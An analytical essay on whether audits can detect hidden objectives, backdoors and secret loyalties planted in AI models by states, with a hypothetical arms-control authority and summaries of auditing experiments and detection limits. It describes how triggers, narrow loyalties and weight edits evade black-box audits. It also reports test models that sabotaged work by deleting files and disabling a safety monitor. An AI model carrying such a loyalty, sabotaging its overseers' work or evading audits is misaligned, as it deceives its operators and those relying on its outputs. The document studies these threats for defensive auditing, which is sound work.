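# Audits of AI models for hidden objectives: deterring a state versus proving absence

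## Hidden objectives, model audits and the two things an audit can do

An audit of an AI model for hidden objectives investigates whether the model pursues aims that its owners did not intend and do not know about. Such aims can arise by accident during development, or someone can put them there on purpose. Few actors have better means to do so than a state, and a government that made another institution's AI system secretly serve its interests would gain influence over every decision that relies on that system. Auditors can find some tampering, but they cannot prove that a model is free of it. Whether an audit that misses some cases can still deter a state from trying is an open question. An institution that treats a clean audit as proof that no one has tampered with a model may also give more power to a model that a foreign government controls.

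In a hypothetical case, an international authority oversees an agreement that limits how much computing power each member state may use to train AI models. The states submit declarations, electricity records and lists of chip purchases, and the authority adds satellite images. No staff could read it all, so the authority uses an AI model to flag suspicious sites, which human inspectors then visit. One member state is building a data centre far beyond the limit and wants the model not to flag it.

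### Weights, training and implants

The state cannot make the model do what it wants by editing a rule in the code, because no such rule exists. A model of this sort consists mainly of weights, a very long list of numbers that RAND, an American research organisation, describes as "the learnable parameters that encode the core capabilities of an AI model". Developers set the weights through training, in which they run the model on examples, measure how far its output is from the output they want, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the gap, and repeat this an enormous number of times. Training usually has two stages: pre-training, on a vast body of text largely from public sources, and post-training, on smaller and mostly private collections that shape how the model behaves in use.

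*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) explains that security tools can flag a change to ordinary program code, but doctored training examples become part of what the model has learned and leave no obvious trace in the finished weights. Someone who slips such examples into the authority's training data can change what the model does without adding anything an engineer would recognise as foreign.

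An implant is an objective or behaviour that someone deliberately puts into a model and hides from its owners. The simplest kind is a backdoor with a fixed trigger. The attacker chooses both the trigger, which is the input or circumstance that switches the implant on, and the behaviour that follows. In the authority's case, the model might rate a site as harmless whenever the declaration carries a certain unusual file number. It would handle every other file as its owners expect.

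Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, say a model has a secret loyalty when it advances the interests of a specific actor, the principal, and nobody has disclosed this to the model's operators, auditors or users. The principal might be an adversary state or an executive at an AI company. Here it is the member state with the data centre. The essay *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* distinguishes the two by what the attacker has to specify. A backdoor attacker fixes both the trigger and the behaviour during training, whereas an attacker instilling a secret loyalty supplies only a goal, and the model selects actions that serve it in whatever situation comes up. This requires much more of the model, which must represent who the principal is and what the principal wants, recognise an opening, estimate the risk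 of exposure and pick an action that fits.

Many implants would fall somewhere between these poles. Kwon and colleagues place them on two dimensions, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a research organisation's short summary of the paper, sets out:

- Breadth of activation runs from a narrow trigger that the attacker defined to a continuous assessment of context by the model.
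- Breadth of action runs from one action that the attacker specified beforehand to actions that the model selects for itself.

The file-number backdoor is narrow in both its trigger and its behaviour. A model that is broad in both would take the member state's interests into account in every file it processed. It might discount a satellite image or draft a memo that sends the inspectors elsewhere. If the authority used it to prepare training data for a successor, it might pass the loyalty on. Mixed cases are also possible. A password could switch on an open-ended loyalty, or the model could recognise the state's sites under any description but only lower their risk score. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, treat the fixed-trigger backdoor and the full secret loyalty as two ends of a spectrum. They built experimental models of an intermediate type,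 which favour one politician but only under narrow conditions.

How close the ambitious end is remains a matter of judgement. Banerjee and Aarne wrote that the models of their day lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an attacker, but that models might acquire all three in the near future. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* is less reassuring on one point, because it treats the ability to train a model into the intended loyalty as already present or nearly so. It puts the threshold for catastrophe mainly at the point when AI systems can train their own successors. The member state only wants one building overlooked, and a basic backdoor would be enough for that. Banerjee and Aarne regard such a backdoor as technically feasible already.

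The two kinds of implant pose different search problems for an auditor. A trigger can be almost any string of characters, image or turn of phrase, so nobody can list the candidates. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that there are far fewer plausible principals. The authority could begin with its own membership roll. But each name on the roll takes more work to check than a suspected trigger, which an auditor can test by entering it and reading the output. To test for loyalty to a government, the auditor has to vary the situation many times and separate consistent favouritism from noise. And if the loyalty stays dormant until someone enters a password, the short list of principals helps much less.

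### The state as an adversary

Banerjee and Aarne rate nation-states as the most likely attackers on the integrity of AI systems. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), sorts attackers by the size of operation they can mount. A well-known criminal hacker group can field roughly ten experienced professionals for several months with up to $1 million. A leading state-sponsored group can field a hundred people for a year with up to $10 million, and the most capable states can run more than a hundred operations of that size annually. For a handful of top priorities, those states can commit a thousand specialists for years and up to $1 billion. The report deals with the theft of AI research secrets, but a state could use the same resources for an implant. That task may well be harder, because a thief has to read something and carry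 it off, whereas the member state has to alter data or weights and keep the alteration in place, unnoticed, until it has served its purpose.

A state would get in mostly by the methods of ordinary espionage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list bribing, extorting or seducing staff, and placing the state's own candidate in a job. A network intrusion can exploit stolen credentials or a "zero-day", a software flaw unknown to the defenders. Supply-chain attacks go through vendors, front companies or outside code that the developer builds into its systems. The route a state needs depends on where it wants to intervene. According to Banerjee and Aarne, an outsider can poison the public text that developers collect for pre-training, but cannot control whether the poisoned text survives filtering or has the intended effect. Tampering with post-training data or swapping the finished weights for a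 doctored copy usually requires an insider. A member state of the authority has an advantage over a distant hacker, because it may lend the authority staff, sit on its committees and supply some of the records on which the authority trains its model.

Criminals have much less reason than states to implant a hidden objective in a model. Banerjee and Aarne leave financially motivated groups off their list of main threats because an implant takes great technical effort and pays poorly compared with ransomware or selling stolen data. A state gains strategic advantage from an implant, but it also has more to lose from discovery, which could bring diplomatic damage, sanctions or retaliation.

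A careless developer's faulty training can produce a model with objectives that nobody chose, a problem that researchers call emergent misalignment. An audit may find such objectives, and the prospect of an audit may make the developer more careful. But deterrence requires someone who can still decide against planting the objectives, and in this case no one is considering whether to plant them.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* holds that the leaders of AI projects, rather than foreign governments, pose the greatest risk of introducing secret loyalties, especially where they have replaced their employees with AI systems that answer only to them. The paper examines how a small group might seize power. A body that polices states would more naturally suspect a state, although a state could work through an executive.

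### What an audit examines

Researchers define alignment auditing in slightly different ways. *AuditBench* (2026) describes it as investigating AI systems for "hidden or unintended behaviors", which covers accidents as well as sabotage. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) credits Marks and colleagues with introducing the alignment audit as a systematic investigation into whether a model that seems well-behaved is pursuing a hidden misaligned objective. The paper also distinguishes two questions that are easy to confuse, whether a model has such an objective and what the objective is. The authority would care about both, because knowing only that something is wrong with the model would give it a reason to switch the model off but no idea which member to confront.

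Auditors can start with a black-box audit, in which they see only the model's outputs for the inputs they choose. They might submit a hundred invented declarations twice, changing only the country named, and compare which sites the model flags. This would expose a crude bias, but it would miss one triggered by a particular file number unless an auditor happened to enter that number.

A white-box audit adds access to the model's weights and to its internal activity as it processes a file. The auditors look for anomalies there, often using mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer how a model arrives at its output. They would naturally look for any internal sign that the model handles one member state differently from the rest. This takes more skill and computing power than questioning the model, and the owner has to give the auditors access to its most valuable asset.

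The training data are a third source of evidence, and using them does not require catching the model misbehaving. Auditors search the data for doctored examples, check where each batch came from, and try to trace a suspicious behaviour back to the samples that produced it. This is hard because a leading model's training data can run to trillions of tokens, the fragments of words in which models process text.

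Auditors can also examine the records of development, which show who could change the data, who approved the model for use, and what copies the developer saved along the way. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signed copies of the weights at each stage, so that auditors can compare a later version with a trusted earlier one, the reference weights. The comparison takes little computation. A computer calculates a short fingerprint, called a hash, from each file, and if a single weight differs, the hashes differ too. This catches a doctored copy substituted for the approved model, but not an implant that was already in the reference weights. It also does not work well in the middle of training, when the weights change constantly by design. Repeating the whole run as a check is difficult too, because training is not deterministic, and two runs without tampering can end in different weights.

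### Deterrence before the act, assurance after it

When an audit finds no hidden objective, the authority has a clean result. By then, the audit may or may not have served its other purpose of deterring a state from planting one.

Before it acts, a state will consider how likely auditors are to find an implant, how hard it would be to evade them, and what would follow if it failed. If the prospect of an audit leads the state to drop the plan, the audit has deterred it, possibly before any auditor has begun work. Afterwards, the authority using the model has to decide what it is justified in believing about it. A statement that the model contains no implant is a positive assurance. It claims much more than a statement that competent people looked and found none, because a single discovery proves that an implant is present, while proof of absence would have to rule out every trigger and every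 principal. Banerjee and Aarne accept that complete certainty about a model may never be attainable, so they also recommend restricting and monitoring models in use.

*What Deters and Why* (2018), a RAND study of how to prevent attacks by one state on another, reviews theorists' distinction between deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment. Denial makes an attack likely to fail or too difficult to be worth trying, while punishment threatens a severe response, which need not be connected with the original target. For the member state, denial is the prospect that auditors will find the backdoor and remove it before the next round of inspections, or that only a far more elaborate implant could get past them. Punishment might be expulsion from the agreement, or sanctions. An audit can help with both, but punishment also requires someone to establish who planted the implant and be willing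 to act on it. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* says the aim is to make installation hard enough, and the consequences severe enough, that a rational actor does not try, even if installation remains possible. The essay also concedes that agents of a state are hard to prosecute and hard to eject fully from a network.

According to *What Deters and Why*, some classic theorists consider denial more persuasive than punishment, because an opponent can see a defender's forces but has to guess at its willingness to retaliate. This argument applies only partly to audits, because an auditor's skill is less visible than troops at a border, and the authority would have to find a way to demonstrate it. *What Deters and Why* also argues that a deterrent works only to the extent that it affects the other side's perceptions, and that governments compare a course of action with their alternatives.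 A state that can disguise its data centre as a steelworks may abandon the implant without considering the audits at all, while a state that sees no other way to keep its secret may accept a risk that looks absurd to outsiders.

Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the auditors find half of all implants of the kind the state has in mind, and that the state knows this. If caught, it would lose its place in the agreement and much of its trade with the other members. It will not accept an even chance of that, so it gives up the plan, though it might have gone ahead with less to lose or more to gain. The audit deters the state even though it misses half of these implants.

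A few months later the authority receives the clean result, together with a proposal to let the model close cases without human review. The result is accurate, but the same audit would have missed the backdoor half the time if there were one. The authority has another reason for confidence, because the prospect of an audit may have deterred the state from planting a backdoor. But that depends on a foreign government's private calculations, which the authority cannot inspect. Deterring one member also gives the authority no reason to trust another that has more to hide or has learned where the auditors fail to look.

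The opposite can also happen. The authority might order a much more thorough audit and tell no one. The state, expecting only a cursory check, bribes an engineer and has a doctored copy of the model installed. The auditors compare the weights in use with the reference weights, and the fingerprints do not match. The audit could not deter the state, which did not know how thorough it would be, but it gave the authority strong evidence of the substitution. Had the fingerprints matched, the authority could have ruled out a substitution since the day it made the reference copy, though it would have learned nothing about what happened before that day.

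An audit backed by a famous laboratory but with little ability to find implants will still deter member states for as long as they believe in it. These states recruit insiders, and sooner or later one of them will find out how the audit works. The audit will then no longer deter that state, though its clean results will look the same as before.

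## What audits have found in models with planted objectives

Researchers cannot measure how well auditors do on ordinary models, because nobody knows which of those models contain an implant. Instead, they plant an objective in a model, give the model to auditors who do not know the objective, and compare the auditors' report with what was planted. Since 2025, the results of such tests have ranged from complete failure to complete success. The authority and the member state with the data centre would both want to know where the authority's audit falls in that range. That depends heavily on what the auditors can inspect and whether they already suspect someone.

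### What the auditors could inspect

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, introduced the blind auditing game in March 2025, and most later tests build on it. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. A red team trained a model with a hidden objective and kept the details behind a strict information barrier. The objective was to do whatever the model had learned that reward models score highly, including things that users plainly did not want. Developers use reward models in post-training to score a model's answers roughly as a human rater would. The red team had invented 52 quirks for these reward models. One was that they gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so the trained model added chocolate to dishes where it did not belong.

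Four other teams, who knew none of this, investigated the model. To succeed, a team had to explain what caused the odd behaviour and list more than 90% of the quirks. Three teams had the model's weights and samples of its training data, about what a developer's own staff would have before a release, and all three succeeded. On one team, a single researcher made the decisive discovery in 90 minutes, while the other two teams needed 10 and 31 researcher-hours. The fourth team could only send the model inputs and read its outputs, like any customer. After more than 70 researcher-hours, it had found fewer than 15% of the quirks and had no correct explanation for them.

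The training data explained more of the difference than the weights did. About one text in 10,000 in the data sample discussed the quirks openly, and all three successful teams got their answer by finding those texts. Two of them used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity down into separate features, many of which people can name. The third, which the organisers had asked not to use autoencoders, never used the weights. It wrote the opening words of the model's replies and let the model continue, which produced telltale phrases such as "reward model" that the team could look up in the data. A made-up name that happened to recur in the texts had led the team to them slightly sooner. Marks and colleagues later found that a simple search by meaning would have worked as well for the quickest team as its autoencoder did.

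The paper also acknowledges that the game may have been unrealistically easy for anyone with access to the data, because those texts described the objective openly. The authority would be unlikely to find a foreign government's objective written out in a model's training data.

The team without data could still have found the answer. The model described the invented research on reward models in detail when asked about it by name, and one of the successful teams had elicited mentions of that research just by writing the start of the model's replies hundreds of times and reading how they continued. The team without data also noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. But it could not narrow down the possible explanations. For example, it could not rule out that someone had trained the model to show each odd behaviour separately. The training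 data could have ruled this out, because it contained no demonstrations of a few of the behaviours. However, the comparison between teams does not isolate the effect of access, because the teams also differed in size and background, and the one that failed came from outside Anthropic.

Marks and colleagues call their work initial evidence that audits might support positive assurances about the safety of AI systems. But all four teams examined the same model, which did have a hidden objective, so the study did not show how they would have judged a model without one.

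### Automated auditors and uneven results

Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In 2025 Anthropic therefore built AI agents to do the auditing, which could repeat the same investigation many times from the same starting point. Its investigator agent, which could question the model, search the training data and use interpretability tools, solved the original game in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick with an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Anthropic warns that this figure may be unrepresentative, because it used the same game to develop the investigator and to score it. Another agent, which held hundreds of probing conversations and reported anything alarming, found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models, but it also left people many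 suspicious transcripts to read.

All of those attempts on the original game were on one model. *AuditBench* tested 56 models, with each of 14 behaviours planted in four of them by different training methods. The behaviours range from constant flattery to a bias against AI regulation that appears only when someone brings up specific legislation. The auditor was again an AI agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the model it was investigating and use one additional tool before submitting ten guesses. A run succeeded if any of the guesses described the planted behaviour. The researchers did 16 runs for every combination of model and tool.

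The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the suspect model. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool had a second AI model write varied text openings, had the suspect model continue them as plain text outside any conversation, and returned the results to the agent.

Those averages combine training methods with very different success rates. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models from the easiest method and 22.2% on models from the hardest. The best tool reached 86.6% on one group of the easier models. On the hardest models, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve tools than with chat alone, and no tool improved its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor who told the member states that its methods catch 58% of implants would be quoting an average over training methods that the researchers chose, but a state would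 choose its own method.

Access to the model's internals helped less than the original game might suggest. On one group of easier models, the white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%, but on the hardest group they lowered it by 3.8 points. The agent had no training data to search, which may explain much of the contrast with the teams that won in 2025. It also used its tools badly, never trying plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it audited a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder turned up features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. *AuditBench* suggests that better agents may need less help of this kind, so some of these failures could disappear with stronger models.

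A success rate per run also does not show what share of implants an audit would catch, because success varies widely between behaviours. The agent with chat alone identified a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. Because failures are concentrated in particular behaviours, an authority that repeats the same audit will mostly find the same things again. If each run on each model instead had an independent 35.5% chance of success, 16 runs would find any given implant at least once in more than 99.9% of cases. Sixteen runs also yield up to 160 guesses. In the experiment, a grader who knew the answer checked the guesses, whereas the authority's staff would have to work out for themselves which, if any, was right.

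### Loyalty to a country or a politician

Four of the 56 models had a secret loyalty, which *AuditBench* describes as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Of the planted behaviours, this is the closest to what the authority has to fear. Anthropic's summary of the benchmark lists it among the behaviours that ordinary questioning often fails to bring out. Such a preference shows only when the conversation turns to the right subject, whereas flattery shows in nearly every reply, and an auditing agent cannot report a preference it never sees. Two of the four models were also among those on which the researchers developed their tools, so a tool's good score on those two would be weaker evidence that it works than a good score on an unfamiliar model.

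Another planted behaviour is closer in structure to the authority's problem. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely noticed this by chatting, and none of the white-box tools helped, but a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation did. The model invented users who introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers, which led the agent to compare how the model treated staff from different AI companies and notice the favouritism. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The authority could try something similar by having its own model invent declarations and checking whether one member state appears more often than it should.

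Lamerton and Roger measured how much auditors need to know beforehand. Their three models, each a different size, encourage users towards extreme harmful acts that would benefit one politician, but only if the user already holds suitably extreme views. On held-out conversations that met these conditions, all three models acted on the loyalty about 70% of the time. The auditors could not see inside the models. In the first set of tests, they used five methods based on fixed, hand-written prompts, such as direct questions about the model's loyalties or the opening words of a confession for the model to complete. Each method produced 30 outputs from every model.

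The researchers then varied what the prompts took for granted:

- Some prompts assumed only that a model might have a hidden objective, or that it might have a secret loyalty.
- Others also drew on the circumstances that switch the loyalty on, without the politician's name.
- Others named the politician but left the circumstances open.

With the first two kinds of prompt, no output from any of the models showed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew exactly what would activate it. With the politician's name, the highest rate was 17%, when the auditors asked the medium-sized model directly. In most other combinations of model and method, the rate was zero or close to it.

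These figures are shares of outputs, and they understate how much knowing the name helped. When auditors who had the name questioned the models directly, all three gave telling answers, at rates between 10% and 17%, while versions of the same models without the loyalty training gave none. An auditor who asked thirty questions about the right person would have had some evidence against each model. However, the researchers picked out the telling answers by hand, already knowing what the loyalty was, and a real auditor would have to recognise them without that knowledge.

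The authority could repeat the questioning for each member state and look for a name that produces different answers from the rest. Lamerton and Roger warn that a thorough search has to combine every plausible principal with every plausible activation condition, which soon becomes impractical. They also tried a more flexible auditor, Petri, an open-source agent from Anthropic that holds whole conversations and adapts as it goes. Without the politician's name, Petri could not reliably distinguish the loyal models from the untrained ones. When it was given the name but not the activation condition, its scores for the two groups were still largely indistinguishable.

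The study did not try white-box methods, which might have done better. A scan of the training data did pick out doctored examples. The loyalty planted in the models was also very narrow, and even with full information about it, Petri brought it out less reliably than the researchers' own test conversations did. The auditors therefore failed partly because these particular models seldom misbehave. This should not reassure the authority much, because the member state needs its implant to act on only one building.

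### Telling a loyal model from a clean one

To show that an audit works, researchers need a seeded test, in which auditors receive both clean and doctored models without knowing which is which. The clean models are needed because an auditor who declares every model compromised will never miss an implant. *AuditBench* contains no clean models, so it cannot show how often its auditing agent would have raised a false alarm. It does report that one tool, meant to make models more honest, often led them to admit to faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated.

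*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did include clean models. It tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic carries out before releasing a model. The auditors received five variants of a Claude model. Three sabotaged work for Anthropic, for instance by deleting files or disabling a safety monitor they were supposed to repair, and two did not. Petri ran first, producing about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Then a human researcher, who has the same role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to review the results and say which models were saboteurs.

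He classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the two benign models. But one benign model had given a plainly false report when acting as a monitor, which would have called for further investigation in a real audit.

The agent would have done much worse alone. Its summary report and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs, the most egregious one. Petri had also recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, and in some transcripts the model stated its intention. The notes on individual conversations almost always flagged this correctly. The agent left this evidence out when it condensed thousands of conversations into one report, because all five models, including the benign ones, also misbehaved in other ways. The human found the saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Treutlein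 and colleagues add that the agent would have succeeded unaided if the benign models had behaved as well as the Claude version then publicly available, because the saboteurs would have stood out.

None of the three sabotaging models was trained to hide from auditors. They also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to detect them. The study therefore shows that this audit can catch a model that does little to conceal its sabotage. The study also included only two clean models, which is very few for estimating a false alarm rate.

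False alarms may be a more serious problem in audits for loyalties than in audits for open sabotage. When Lamerton and Roger gave Petri both the politician's name and the activation condition, people who read the transcripts saw loyal behaviour in 40% of the audits of the smallest loyal model and in 70% of the audits of the same model without the loyalty. A weak model pressed hard enough with partisan material may give partisan answers whether or not anyone has tampered with it. Before it accused anyone, the authority would need to see how an untampered model answers the same questions, and how its own model answers them about other countries.

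### Testing a particular suspicion

A newer method relies on both kinds of comparison. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) teach a model the behaviour they suspect it of hiding and watch how easily it learns, rather than trying to provoke the behaviour with a clever prompt. A model that already shows the behaviour in some hidden circumstance should need only a small change to show it everywhere, while a model without it has to learn it from scratch.

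The auditors begin by collecting a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour. They train a copy of the model briefly on these, allowing only a small, randomly chosen fraction of its trainable parameters to change. A separate AI model scores how strongly the copy now shows the behaviour. The auditors then repeat the training with all the trainable parameters free to change, and divide the two scores:

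R = score after training a fraction of the parameters / score after training all of them

A value of R near 1 means that training a small fraction of the parameters did almost as much as full training. The auditors compare R with its value for a model they believe is clean, or with the same model's values on unrelated behaviours. The fraction usually has to be between 3% and 25%. If the auditors train too few parameters, neither model learns anything, and if they train too many, both learn equally well.

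In the first test, five models each had a bad habit, such as leaving out obvious risks, that appeared only when their instructions indicated that nobody was checking the replies. Ten conventional attacks, with 100 outputs per attack on each model, could not distinguish these five from counterparts without the habits, but the new method distinguished all five. It also distinguished seven of the models released with *AuditBench* from the original model underlying them. These seven came from the training method that had been hardest for the benchmark's agent, though in a smaller version, and the training examples only had to be related to the hidden behaviour. In Qwen3.6, a publicly available model that nobody had altered for the test, R reached 0.64 for a known tendency to pretend to have run code, and was 0.00 for two behaviours that an extensive search had not found.

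The authority could try this method without knowing that the file number is the trigger. Its staff could write a few hundred sample assessments that play down violations by one member state, do the same for every other member, and see whether the model learns to favour one of them unusually fast. Nobody has shown that this would work for a loyalty. The benchmark's loyal model is not among the seven, which Kane and colleagues chose partly for how clearly they showed their behaviour. They give no rates of false alarms or misses, and they did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit. Auditors must also guess the behaviour first, and the method does not reveal what triggers it. After a positive result, the authority would know that something was wrong but would still lack the file number, which might help to persuade other governments.

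### Which results would hold against a state

| Test | What the auditors had | Result | Clean models for comparison | Adversary it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Three teams with weights and training data, one with outputs only | The three teams with data succeeded, the other failed | None | Someone who leaves written traces in the training data |
| Anthropic's investigator agent | Chat, data search and interpretability tools | 13% of single attempts, 42% with pooled findings | None | The same |
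| *AuditBench* | Chat plus one tool, ten guesses | 35.5% of runs with chat alone, 58.0% with the best tool | None | Someone who has trained the model not to confess |
| Treutlein and colleagues | An agent's transcripts and a human reader | All five models classified correctly, one of three saboteurs apparent from the agent's summary | Two | Someone who makes no effort to hide |
| Lamerton and Roger, fixed prompts | Outputs only | 0% of outputs without the principal's name, at most 17% with it | Untrained versions, 0% | Someone who plants a narrow loyalty |
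| Kane and colleagues | The ability to retrain the model, and examples of the suspected behaviour | Seven benchmark models distinguished from the original | The original model | Someone whose aim the auditors have guessed |

The failed audits in this table are a better guide to what a state could do than the successful ones. If two researchers working with small, freely available models can produce a loyalty that black-box auditors miss, a government with hundreds of specialists presumably can too. The successful audits mostly depended on evidence that a careful state would not provide, such as texts that reveal the objective or obvious sabotage. Audits that need such evidence would still catch the hurried or clumsy operations that states sometimes run.

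Auditors are more likely to keep the benefit of having a named suspect, because a state that can disguise what it has done to a model still cannot remove its name from the authority's membership roll. However, none of these experiments tested a loyalty that only a password activates.

Access to training data should also remain valuable, even if the data contain no incriminating text like that found in 2025. Auditors can use the data to rule out innocent explanations for odd behaviour, which the team without access could not do. This assumes that the auditors get the data the developer really used to train the model, and an insider working for the state might be able to prevent that.

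These percentages do not predict how often the authority's own audit would detect a planted loyalty. Some of the researchers trained their models to withstand interrogation, but none of the studies reports an attempt to defeat a complete audit by an attacker who knew its methods. A state might well try this, and it could practise on the benchmark's agent and tools, which are public. The authority could use much stronger agents than a small AI model with ten guesses, give them the training data and have people read the worst transcripts. The tests cannot show which side would gain more from these improvements. To measure its own detection rate, the authority would have to commission tests in which people who know how its audit works plant loyalties and try to get them past it.

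## What a clean result does and does not show

Suppose the authority's auditors find no implant. Medical researchers are in a similar position when a drug trial ends without any sign of a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarising such trials, warns against concluding from "zero events detected" that a treatment does not cause the effect. It recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply to an audit, but auditors, unlike drug researchers, also have to ask whether the model could detect that it was being tested.

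### How much the tests covered

The easiest audit to analyse is one in which the auditors draw n files at random from the authority's ordinary work, run them through the model and check every answer. If the model misbehaves on a share p of such files, the chance that all n tests come out clean is

(1 − p)^n

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if n random tests show no bad behaviour, the auditors can say with 95% confidence that its rate in such tests is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, regulators require this rule for side effects that did not appear in trials.

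A million clean tests therefore put the activation rate below three in a million. At a rate just under that limit, a billion uses would still produce about 3,000 activations, and the member state with the data centre may need only one. Three in a million is only an upper limit, since a model with no implant would pass the same tests.

The rule also applies to subgroups, but it gives weaker assurance about each one. If the authority had a hundred members and spread its tests evenly among them, only 10,000 would concern the state that had tampered with the model. Those tests could not rule out misbehaviour on up to 3 in 10,000 of that state's files.

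All these figures assume that the tests are a random sample of the inputs the model will receive in use. An attacker can break that assumption by choosing a trigger that almost never occurs in a test but appears in use whenever the attacker wants. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyses this difference between testing and use. One of its examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain hardly any snow, bought by someone who lives where it snows all the time.

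An auditor needs about three billion tests to have a 95% chance of hitting a trigger that occurs in one test input out of a billion, and an auditor who runs far fewer learns almost nothing. If harm is measured on a scale from 0 to 1 and the trigger is present every time the model is in use, Srivastava's bound implies that without any tests, no method can guarantee an average error below 0.25 in estimating the harm. After a million tests, the bound is still 0.2498.

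The auditors also cannot try every possible trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^47 possibilities. Trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10^38 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old.

Basing each question on earlier answers helps only if those answers contain a clue to the triggers. Srivastava proves that when the triggers follow no pattern an auditor could pick up, the probability that m questions will hit one is at most m times the triggers' frequency, whatever the auditor's strategy. Real triggers may be easier to find. The file number in the authority's case might have eight digits, and an auditor could try all 100 million values, but would first have to suspect the file number rather than the satellite image or a phrase in the covering letter.

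The calculation changes if auditors can look inside the model. Srivastava considers a probe, a tool that reads the model's internal activity and reports whether an input has switched on the hidden behaviour. If the probe is right 90% of the time, both when the behaviour is on and when it is off, the paper's formula shows that about 62,000 inputs are enough to estimate the risk in use to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. But the auditors would need inputs from real use, and a margin of five points is far too wide for a backdoor that acts on one building. They would also have to know how reliable the probe is for an implant that nobody has seen.

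### What the cryptographic limit covers

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. An efficient test is one whose running time stays manageable as the model grows. The assumptions, like those behind the security of digital signatures, are that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution.

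The proof's scope depends on what the auditors can see. If they see only outputs, it covers any model, including a language model, and they cannot find even one input on which the doctored version and the original differ. If they also have the weights and the training data, the proof covers only two simple types of network, one of which has a single hidden layer, whereas language models have many. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether other popular training methods also allow undetectable tampering.

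*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that whether an auditor can find a backdoor in a language model depends largely on how the attacker planted it. An attacker who works only through doctored training examples, each labelled with the response the attacker wants, relies on the model to learn from them which inputs count as triggers. Another training run can learn the same rule, so an auditor who has the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the process and recover it. A rule too hard for the auditor to learn would also be too hard for the model, so the attacker could not install it this way.

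Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker trained each one to reply with a fixed sentence whenever a list of 16 numbers met a secret condition. When the condition concerned a single position in the list, the models learned to recognise it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the auditor's copies recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the condition depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both the models and the copies stayed at about 50%, or chance, even with 10,000 trigger examples.

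This result favours auditors less than it may seem to, because Kaneko's auditor starts with examples of the trigger, and the authority's auditors have none. In another experiment, the auditor had to find its own examples with an existing search tool. This worked when the trigger was up to eight secret strings that had to appear together, though the auditor usually needed more examples for three or more strings, and it mostly failed at ten. The tool also searched for inputs that made the model produce one known, hostile sentence. The authority's auditors would have to search for inputs that make the model rate a site as harmless, and many honest files do that.

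Kaneko's proof does not apply to an attacker who edits the weights directly or tampers with the randomness used in training. The paper cites earlier work that built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A state with an insider who can edit the finished weights can therefore hide an objective in ways that are unavailable to a state that can only poison training text.

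Even a backdoor that nobody can find beforehand may be detectable when it fires. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a game in which a defender receives a model and one input and must decide whether that input is the trigger. The defender repeatedly trains new models on samples of the suspect model's answers, and flags the input if most of them disagree with the suspect model about it. This works for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently, provided the backdoor changes few enough answers. A backdoor that changes fewer answers is harder to find in an audit before use, but this defence is more likely to catch it because the new models are less likely to learn from a corrupted answer.

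The guarantee holds only if the attacker's method has to work for a trigger picked at random. An attacker free to choose the trigger could easily escape detection. Christiano and colleagues also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for general computer circuits, because an attacker can scramble a circuit so that nobody can tell how it works. They consider it unlikely that ordinary training would produce the scrambled circuits in their proof. A state could use other methods, but it would have to get such a circuit into a working language model. Christiano and colleagues also suggest that access to the training process might be enough to detect the trigger despite the scrambling.

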